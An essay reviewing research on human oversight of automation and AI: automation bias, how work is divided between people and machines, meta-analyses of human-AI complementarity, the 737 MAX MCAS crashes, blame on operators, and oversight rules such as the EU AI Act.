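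Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). The data do not show how many harmful actions users stopped or missed.

The agent asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, but only 11 per cent of its stops were to get approval before acting, and 35 per cent were to offer a choice between approaches. Its questions are therefore a poor substitute for the user's own checks.

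### What reduces over-reliance

Displaying a machine's confidence can help people decide when to follow it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict others' incomes with a model's help. Participants who saw the model's confidence followed its predictions more often when that confidence was higher. Their accuracy did not improve, however, because they had little knowledge to add when the model's confidence was low.

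A rating from other models may work better. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors used ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who did not, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. But because the researchers had planted the errors, the other models were not especially likely to repeat them. In a situation the models were not built for, several may make the same mistake, and the light could turn green on a wrong answer, just as a single model can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

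Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without visual explanations and by 9.1 points with them. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

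In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check. Highlighting a route through a maze makes it easy to check, but a radiologist must still use judgement to assess a highlighted patch on an X-ray.

Sources can mislead for the same reason. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions alone, then see a language model's answer with its citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When the doctors were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. A citation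 that only looks relevant may therefore be worse than none, though the numbers are small and the doctors judged the support themselves, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

Another common remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the model's. Chanda's doctors did this and still abandoned some right answers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found the same among pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before seeing AI advice. Wrong advice made them drop a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent), and advice corrected a wrong judgement in 29. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so we cannot tell how much deciding first helped.

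In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had people choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from an AI. People relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when the screen simply showed it with an explanation. However, they liked those three designs less. In a busy clinic, deciding first also takes time on every case to prevent mistakes in a few, so it makes most sense where mistakes have serious consequences.

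Making corrections easier is probably cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when it took extra effort.

Attempts to reduce automation bias have had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that training about the bias reduced errors of commission but not omission, and that two-person crews did no better than individuals. In an earlier study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, found that instructions meant to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect, though pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

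## Dividing the work, and whether the combination does better

A person who has to accept or reject a machine's answers can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Designers can remove some of these decisions by giving the person and the machine different parts of the job, but they then need to know which is better at each part.

### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, who were studying air traffic control, listed what people and machines each do better. They thought machines were faster, stronger and better at repetition, calculation and doing many things at once. They considered people better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, generalising from particular cases and using judgement. A designer could use the list to assign each task in a new system to whichever was better at it.

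The list supports keeping people to handle unmodelled situations, because it assigns improvisation to humans. But some of its entries are out of date. Software now recognises many kinds of pattern better than most people do, so designers would have to keep revising the list.

Price pointed out in 1985 that the method also requires large amounts of data on human performance, adjusted to the conditions of each new design, and he doubted that such data would ever exist. Jamieson and Skraaning, who cite him in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, think events have proved him right.

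In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods raised a more basic objection. Automating one part of a job changes the other parts, but the list treats each part as something a designer can move from person to machine without affecting the rest. A pilot with a navigation computer no longer has to work out the route, but has to program the computer and keep track of its modes. The list also treats improvising and routine control as separate abilities. If Bainbridge was right that operators learn to improvise by controlling the process, a designer who follows the list and gives all the routine control to the machine will weaken the operators' ability to improvise, which the design relies on.

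### Levels and stages of automation

Designers can also divide a single task between a person and a computer. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for describing how the task is divided. In the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens used in 2000, the person does everything at level 1. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the option before carrying it out. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person. A coding agent that asks permission before each command is at level 5, and moves to at least level 7 if the user turns off the requests.

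Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added that a task has four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation. The table applies their stages to giving a hospital patient a drug by infusion.

| Stage | Less automation | More automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A screen displays every reading | Software picks out the abnormal readings |
| Analysing it | Software plots a trend | Software offers a diagnosis |
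| Choosing an action | Software lists possible treatments | Software selects one treatment |
| Carrying it out | A nurse sets the pump | The pump changes the dose by itself |

A hospital could fully automate diagnosis and still leave treatment to a doctor. A single number for how automated the whole system is would not show that division.

Some organisations have found levels too rigid. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had taught their pilots a simple ladder of levels. Several abandoned it because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the flight director and the automatic thrust separately, in combinations that do not form a ladder. Jamieson and Skraaning also note that the 2016 edition of the SAE driving levels leaves out automatic emergency braking. That was one of the safeguards missing in the Tempe crash, so a car's level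 is a poor guide to some of the features that matter most in an emergency.

### Changing the division during the job

Adaptive automation changes the division of work while the job is under way. For example, a system might take over fuel management when a pilot is busy and return it when the flight is quiet. The trigger could be a drop in the pilot's performance, a physical sign of overload, or an event such as the start of the approach. Supporters hope that regular spells of manual work will limit complacency and keep skills fresh. Parasuraman and colleagues tested a simple version in one of their flight experiments.

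Triggers based on workload are risky in situations the system was not built for. Unfamiliar situations usually make people busier, so a system that takes on more work as people get busier would take over more just when its rules no longer fit. Sensor readings are also a weak indicator of what a person understands, as Smith, Endsley and Clark found. Scheduled periods of manual control avoid both problems because the system does not have to assess the situation or the person.

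### The trade-off between routine and failure

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level or covered later stages of the task. Few experiments reported enough detail to compare effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

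People and machines together did better with more automation, as long as it worked (an average tau of +0.51). When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had worked with more automation did worse (−0.34). They also tended to report lower workload (−0.24) and to have less situation awareness (−0.29). Wickens named this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

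The trade-off was sharpest between systems that only gathered and analysed information and systems that also helped to select the action. In the six experiments that included both kinds, the averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions themselves helps people maintain situation awareness. They recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a breakdown would be serious.

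The −0.90 needs caution. Judging by the results for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and the same small team ran both. Kendall's tau also gives only the direction of an effect. A designer who wants to know whether more automation is worth having needs its size too. Suppose more automation saves one unit of cost in every routine case but adds 200 units of loss to every failure. If f is the share of cases in which it fails, more automation pays when

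(1 − f) × 1 > f × 200, or f < 1/201

which is about 0.5 per cent. Engineers can estimate f for known faults from past records, but for situations that nobody has foreseen they can only guess.

Most unmodelled situations also differ from a breakdown because the machine keeps working, so somebody has to notice its mistake before anyone can correct it. A robotaxi that misreads a row of cones, for example, keeps driving. The people in these experiments instead had to resume a task that the machine had stopped doing, much as the Air France crew did when their autopilot disconnected. People with more automation had lower situation awareness, which suggests that they would also be slower to notice a mistake, but the figures for breakdowns do not measure this.

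### The dispute over realistic control rooms

The trade-off may not hold for experts at work. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested it with licensed nuclear crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full control room simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation instead of falling. The researchers found no sign of the expected effects on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

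Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. The automation, software that guided crews through procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, kept working when a valve failed to close. More help from working software could plausibly make a stuck valve easier to deal with. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it could have missed a real difference.

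They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that without knowing the current readings. The operators' own ratings of how far automation left them out of the loop did fit the trade-off.

The objection about the valve is the strongest, because a prediction about automation failure can only be tested when the automation fails. But the stuck valve is still informative about cases where something goes wrong in the plant while the software keeps working. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) continues the dispute over which failures make a fair test. It argues that definitions of automation failure can be too narrow as well as too broad, and reviews three aviation events that challenge a narrow one. Under a definition that counts only breakdowns, a machine that works exactly as designed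 in a situation its designers never considered has not failed.

Jamieson and Skraaning have a good point about who took part in the earlier experiments, since only four of the 18 used people other than students. Two of those tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots on work close to their own, while the other two gave military personnel tasks that at best overlapped with their expertise. Of these four, only the experiment with controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. The evidence for the trade-off therefore comes mostly from students doing fairly simple tasks. Wickens and colleagues accept that how strong the trade-off is in real work remains an open question.

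### What complementarity requires

Experiments on the degree of automation compare different ways of dividing work between a person and a machine. To justify keeping the person at all, we also need to know whether the two together outperform whichever of them does better alone. This is called complementarity, and it is a stricter test than whether the two together outperform the person alone. If doctors diagnose more accurately with software than without it, the software might still be more accurate on its own.

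Suppose a person gets 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, a machine gets 90 per cent right, and their errors are independent. The table shows how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurs.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72% | 8% |
| Person wrong | 18% | 2% |

If the pair always chose the right answer when one of them had it, they would reach 72 + 18 + 8 = 98 per cent. But a person who followed the machine in a random 80 per cent of cases would reach only

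0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88 per cent

which is better than the person alone and worse than the machine alone.

The person and the machine disagree in 26 per cent of cases, and the machine is right in 18 of those 26. If the person picks the right side in a share s of the disagreements, the pair's accuracy is 72 + 26s per cent. To beat the machine, s must exceed 18/26, or about 69 per cent. Someone who picks the right side 60 per cent of the time has some ability to tell good advice from bad, but the pair would reach only 87.6 per cent.

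The 98 per cent also depends on the errors being independent. If the person were right in only half of the cases that the machine gets wrong, instead of 80 per cent of them, perfect selection would give 95 per cent. Complementarity therefore requires the person to be right in enough of these cases and to recognise them.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for complementarity in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many experiments tested more than one condition or outcome, which gave 370 effects in all.

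To combine accuracy, error and quality scores, they used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = (average of combination − average of comparison) / standard deviation

Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by their pooled standard deviation and multiplied by a correction for small samples, which is about 0.98 for two groups of 20. If people working alone average 70 points and the standard deviation is 10, a g of 0.5 means that people and the system together average about 75.

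People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that compared different tasks using the same design, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. If the people's errors and the AI's were independent, choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given about 95 per cent on the birds, so the pair achieved roughly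 two-thirds of the possible gain over people alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Another, simpler reason may be that the person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. When unsure, people may tend to keep their own answer, which is a good default only if they are better at the task than the AI. Automation bias can also lower the combined result.

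The kind of task mattered too. Combinations did worse than the better partner alone when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = +0.19), but with only 34 effects it was not clearly different from zero. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

### The 2026 update

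Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) warn in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the effect sizes in the 2024 analysis come mostly from experiments done before the current generation of language models, often with simple classifiers. An update by the 2024 team covers only generative AI, which produces text or images.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents do nearly all of the review. The agents started from a set of known papers and followed citations in both directions, which produced 15,495 records. They read the titles and abstracts, kept 2,403 papers, tried to obtain and read the full texts, and included 420. They then extracted the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes, and the system calculated the results. The system repeats the process on a schedule, so the estimates change as new studies appear.

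In the release of 26 October 2026, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53 across 1,955 effects), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure rests on less than a tenth of the data, because only 171 of the effects, from 54 experiments, came with a measure of the AI alone. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the loss to −0.20. The first figure may be too high, because smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when researchers do not publish disappointing results.

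The automated method adds its own uncertainty. An auditing agent, built on a model from a different company, checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full texts, and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues checked a similar number of papers themselves but describe this as a sanity check. Two models can also make the same mistake. Still, the update reached the same broad result as the earlier review, which people did by hand on an almost entirely different set of studies. An error in the pipeline is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

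The 2024 gain in cases where people were stronger than the AI did not clearly reappear in the update. Working with AI improved people's performance by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where people were stronger. When people are stronger, comparing the combination with people alone is the same as comparing it with the better of the two, which is the comparison that gave +0.46 in 2024. The later finding is exploratory and comes from different tasks, so it does not refute the earlier one. But it makes it risky to assume that a person who is better than a generative model will gain much from working with it.

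### What the averages reveal about unmodelled situations

About 85 per cent of the effects in the 2024 analysis came from tasks in which people chose between options that the experimenters had set in advance. Such tasks resemble situations that somebody has foreseen. A driver facing a traffic break for the first time has no set options, and the right response may be one that nobody would have listed. Creative tasks are more open, but writing a good text is not much like recognising that a machine has misinterpreted a situation.

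Overall averages can also hide what happens in rare cases. Suppose a person's involvement lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point in routine cases, which are 99 per cent of the total, and raises it by 30 points in the unmodelled 1 per cent. The average change is

0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 30 = −0.69 percentage points

Keeping the person reduces total harm if an error in an unmodelled case does more than 0.99 / 0.30 = 3.3 times as much harm as a routine one. A researcher who measured only overall accuracy would instead conclude that the machine should work alone. Vaccaro and colleagues write more generally that it may be worth including people who reduce rare but very harmful errors, even where AI is more accurate on average.

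The negative averages therefore do not refute the case for a human safeguard, but they weaken the common assumption that adding a person can only help. People who can overrule a stronger machine also overrule some of its correct answers. In the invented example, this adds one error per hundred routine cases.

The more hopeful finding from 2024, the gain where people are stronger, may not apply to unmodelled situations, even though people may well be stronger in them. The finding comes from comparing people and AI over whole tasks. Someone classifying birds could rely mainly on their own judgement throughout. A person supervising a good machine is usually the weaker partner, and becomes the stronger one only in occasional cases that may look like all the others. If they do not notice the change, they will probably behave as people do beside a stronger AI. Neither meta-analysis reports a separate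 result for this case.

It is also uncertain how often people are stronger than machines in unfamiliar situations. Margondai and colleagues argue that people keep a decisive advantage on novel problems, citing ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to be unfamiliar. People succeeded in 62 per cent of 13,405 attempts, while leading AI systems scored under 5 per cent when the test came out in 2025. AI has improved so quickly on such puzzles that those scores are no longer good evidence about current systems. People and machines were also tested separately, so even a large human lead would not show that the two do better together.

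Dividing the work in advance may help with some of these problems. In the 2026 update, combinations did better, by both comparisons, when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This supports the basic idea behind Fitts's list only weakly, because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons it made, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that fixed the division beforehand, too few to show a clear effect.

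A division of work between a person and a machine can only reflect what the designers already know about each one's strengths. If something they did not anticipate comes up in the machine's share, the person may not be looking at it. For example, a hospital might let software sort scans and send only the doubtful ones to a doctor. This is sensible for familiar diseases, but a scan with signs of a disease new to the software could end up among those no doctor reads.

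## Authority, responsibility and oversight in name only

A hospital could require a doctor to sign off every scan so that none depends on software alone. But if the doctor has only ten seconds for each scan, the signature may change nothing. Whether a human safeguard works depends partly on what the organisation lets the person know and do.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They propose four conditions for doing this, and count oversight as effective only if the person overseeing the system meets all of them.

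| Condition | What it means | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can do something that changes the outcome | The stop button is broken, or managers ignore objections by default |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation, the risk and the possible remedies | The screen shows a score but not the facts behind it |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | The job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
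| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | A recruiter who checks software for unfairness must also invite only the top candidates |

Competence is not on the list because it only makes a person more likely to know what to do and be able to do it. The conditions are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking university applications may need only the right to disregard the software's ranking.

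Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If so, someone who could not have known about a danger, or could not have prevented it, does not deserve blame for it. People seem to feel this themselves. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

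The overseer's intentions are the condition for effective oversight that designers can influence least. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but suggests that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions in their 2026 framework, but judge effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. This test is closer to what matters, but it is difficult to apply when harm is rare, because years may pass without an accident even if the overseer is useless. An organisation can, however, check the four conditions before it switches the system on.

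The framework turns the conditions into more practical questions. Does the relevant information reach the overseer in time? Can they notice it and interpret it correctly? Do they have the authority and skill to intervene, and is intervening feasible given the effort and cost? When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

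They also argue that oversight usually needs people beyond the one who checks individual outputs. Someone with the power to have the system retrained or redesigned should look for patterns across many cases, and someone should enforce the rules and contracts that apply to the system. A reviewer who is too busy to investigate an odd case can then at least report it to a colleague who has time.

### A reviewer with ten seconds per case

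Oversight is nominal if any of the four conditions is missing, because the person then cannot change the outcome or will not try. Suppose software decides claims at a benefits agency, and an official has ten seconds to approve or reject each decision. Her reject button works, and she is alert and wants to get the decisions right. But at 240 words a minute, she can read only 40 words of each file, so she will not find out if the software refuses a claim because it misread a letter on page four.

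Her oversight is nominal for that kind of error but real for others, since ten seconds is enough to notice that a claimant's age is recorded as 212. It therefore makes more sense to ask which errors a reviewer could catch than whether the whole job is nominal. She would often miss a situation the system was not built for, because it can look ordinary at first glance.

A fixed time limit on every case does more harm than the workload alone would. At ten seconds each, she gets through 2,520 claims in a seven-hour day. If she could spend five minutes on each of 25 claims, they would take 125 minutes and leave about seven seconds for each of the rest. She could then read the letter in those 25 cases and still get through the same number of claims, provided that a seven-second look is enough to pick the right ones.

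If her manager judges her on claims per hour, she has an incentive to approve everything. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may let a wrong output stand if they have to file a report whenever they overrule the system. But they expect that having to justify decisions could make some people more attentive, so the effect of such a rule is hard to predict.

How often a reviewer overrules the software is a poor measure of whether she has any effect, because even a perfect reviewer would rarely overrule a very reliable system. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites European and British guidance that a decision should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. A more informative test is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its coding agent.

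### What Boeing assumed about its pilots

Airline pilots have authority, training and every reason to want a safe flight. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX relied on them to correct a failure but did not properly check that they could. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how this happened.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the wings already met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from either of two angle sensors could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

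Aircraft manufacturers must classify how serious each possible failure would be, and more serious classes bring stricter safety requirements. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and would follow the procedures they had memorised. Guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed these assumptions.

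Assuming that pilots will always correct a failure makes it look less serious, which can lower the standard that the machine has to meet. As an invented example, suppose a failure happens ten times a year across a fleet and always causes a crash unless the crew responds correctly. Crashes would rise from none to two a year if one crew in five failed to do so.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the simulated tail directly, without reproducing a sensor fault that could set off MCAS. The pilots felt the controls get heavier and saw the nose drop and a wheel beside them turn with the tail. The accident crews faced all this, but they also had a shaking control column, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed.

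On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, a left-side sensor read about 20 degrees too high. In about six minutes, the aircraft automatically pushed its nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered each push until the last few, which they only partly corrected, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the crew apparently used the cutout switches that disconnect the motor moving the tail, as the procedure required. But the tail was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. Based on the flight data, the motor appears to have been on again about half a minute before the crash. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

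The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight survived the same fault. After several pushes, they noticed that the aircraft was moving its own nose down. The captain switched off the motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return almost at once and switched it off again. He then adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. His success shows that recovery was possible, but even his crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

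In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to make Boeing and other manufacturers review every safety assessment that assumed pilots would act immediately and correctly, this time including all the alerts that might accompany the failure. It also asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem. The NTSB wanted better methods for testing assumptions about pilots and rules requiring manufacturers to use them. It also called for design standards for cockpit systems that make clear which action comes first, and for a requirement to install such systems.

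The NTSB based these recommendations on preliminary accident reports. It argued that aircraft designs should limit the consequences of human error, without claiming that the crews had made no mistakes. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already concluded in 2002 that the existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

### Who gets the blame

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. She called the operator's position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations responsible for it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of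 Air France Flight 447.

The prosecution after the Tempe crash partly supports her. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and only the car's operator was prosecuted. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. The NTSB had cited her distraction in the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

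However, the operator had some power to intervene, since she could probably have braked in time if she had been watching the road. Her self-control is harder to judge, because it is hard to keep watching a system that rarely fails. Sterz and colleagues allow several parties to be responsible for the same risk, which fits this case better than choosing between the operator and the company. Elish's argument holds even if the operator was partly at fault, as long as she carried more of the blame than her share of the control would justify.

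Blame sometimes shifts from the operator to the manufacturer. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion under a deal with US prosecutors, who had charged it with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading FAA officials about MCAS. By then the 737 MAX had crashed twice, killing 346 people, and investigators had examined its design in detail. Evidence about a design is much harder to use than a video of a driver looking at a phone.

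### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Green extends the argument about blame by criticising the rules that put people in these positions. He surveyed 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. Fourteen emphasised human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, required a human to make the final decision when the likely impact was high. The other seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined it precisely.

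Green first objects that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. In London, police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. In several parts of the United States, judges often detained defendants whom an algorithm had advised releasing.

He then argues that the rules make things worse by giving a false sense of security. An agency can adopt an algorithm that the public would otherwise reject, and the agency's leaders can blame the staff who used it if something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

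Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case. The court let judges consider a computer's estimate of whether a defendant would be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the estimate. Green points out that such an estimate can improve sentencing only if it is allowed to change some sentences.

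Some evidence is more favourable to human oversight. Green himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of an algorithm's errors. His cases show officials using oversight to defend algorithms, but do not establish how often agencies would have abandoned an algorithm if they could not promise human review. Some might have used the same algorithm with nobody checking it, which Green does not want either. He would require agencies to publish a justification for each high-stakes algorithm, including evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it.

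*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends this criticism to the way people describe and sell AI. Humanwashing, named by analogy with greenwashing, means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe. The law can encourage this, because an organisation can escape rules on solely automated decisions by saying that a person is involved. "In the loop" is also ambiguous, because keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping her informed, whereas a control loop normally leads to action.

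Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the person has and whether there is any evidence of it. They consider the claim probable humanwashing if the person has no evident effect on the decisions. Asking for evidence is reasonable, but that conclusion would be too quick when the person's job is to handle rare events, because they may have no visible effect for years. Wilson and colleagues also do not measure how common humanwashing is.

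### Accountability, appeals and tests

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. When an agency stops someone's benefits, an official can explain the decision, hear objections and reverse it. The GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome in certain decisions made solely by machine.

An appeal also avoids some of the problems of instant review, because the official has longer than ten seconds and the claimant can point to the letter on page four. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to appeal. Appeals can also be slow, and they are no use after a fatal crash. They are most useful for decisions that someone can reverse before they do much damage, such as a refused loan.

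Accountability is a good reason to name a responsible person only if that person had a real choice. If the agency names the official who has ten seconds per claim, it creates a crumple zone. It would make more sense to name the manager who chose the software and set the time limit.

Another reply is that organisations can test oversight instead of assuming that it works. Green suggests experiments first with members of the public and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system is in use.

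In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a method for testing agents and reviewers as one system. They work for Scale AI, an AI company with a commercial interest in evaluation. The tester sets a target for how often the system must get a case right, and finds the cheapest rule for sending cases to a person that still meets the target. The tester then tries the rule, unchanged, on new cases.

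The test covered 16 AI systems and 750 audit questions about patient records. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent, but reaching 76 per cent required people to review 39.2 per cent of cases for one and 29.6 per cent for the other. A system's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much human work it needs. This result depends on what the tester assumes about the reviewers. The new cases also come from the same kind of work as the old ones, so the method provides weaker evidence about situations the system was not built for.

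Testing people directly takes many trials if the required reliability is high. Suppose 30 crews all respond correctly to a simulated fault. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of that result is

(1 − f)³⁰

which is 5 per cent when f is about 0.095. Thirty successes therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, that nearly one crew in ten would fail. To bring that limit down to one in 100, about 300 crews would have to succeed without a single failure.

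Even a test with ten crews would probably expose a problem that makes one crew in five fail, because the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. But the simulation has to include the alerts that crews would face in flight, and Boeing's did not.

### What current rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

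- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

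Sterz and colleagues find that these duties match their conditions fairly well, except that the law barely covers intentions. They criticise the list as uneven because it mixes specific requirements, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as an understanding of the system's limits. They also question why it singles out automation bias when exhaustion and other biases matter too. Being aware of automation bias may not help much, since training people about it reduced only one kind of error in Skitka's experiment.

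These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

US aviation law makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as necessary. The AI Act instead places its main duties on the companies that supply and use a system, and does not make the overseer personally answerable for the outcome.

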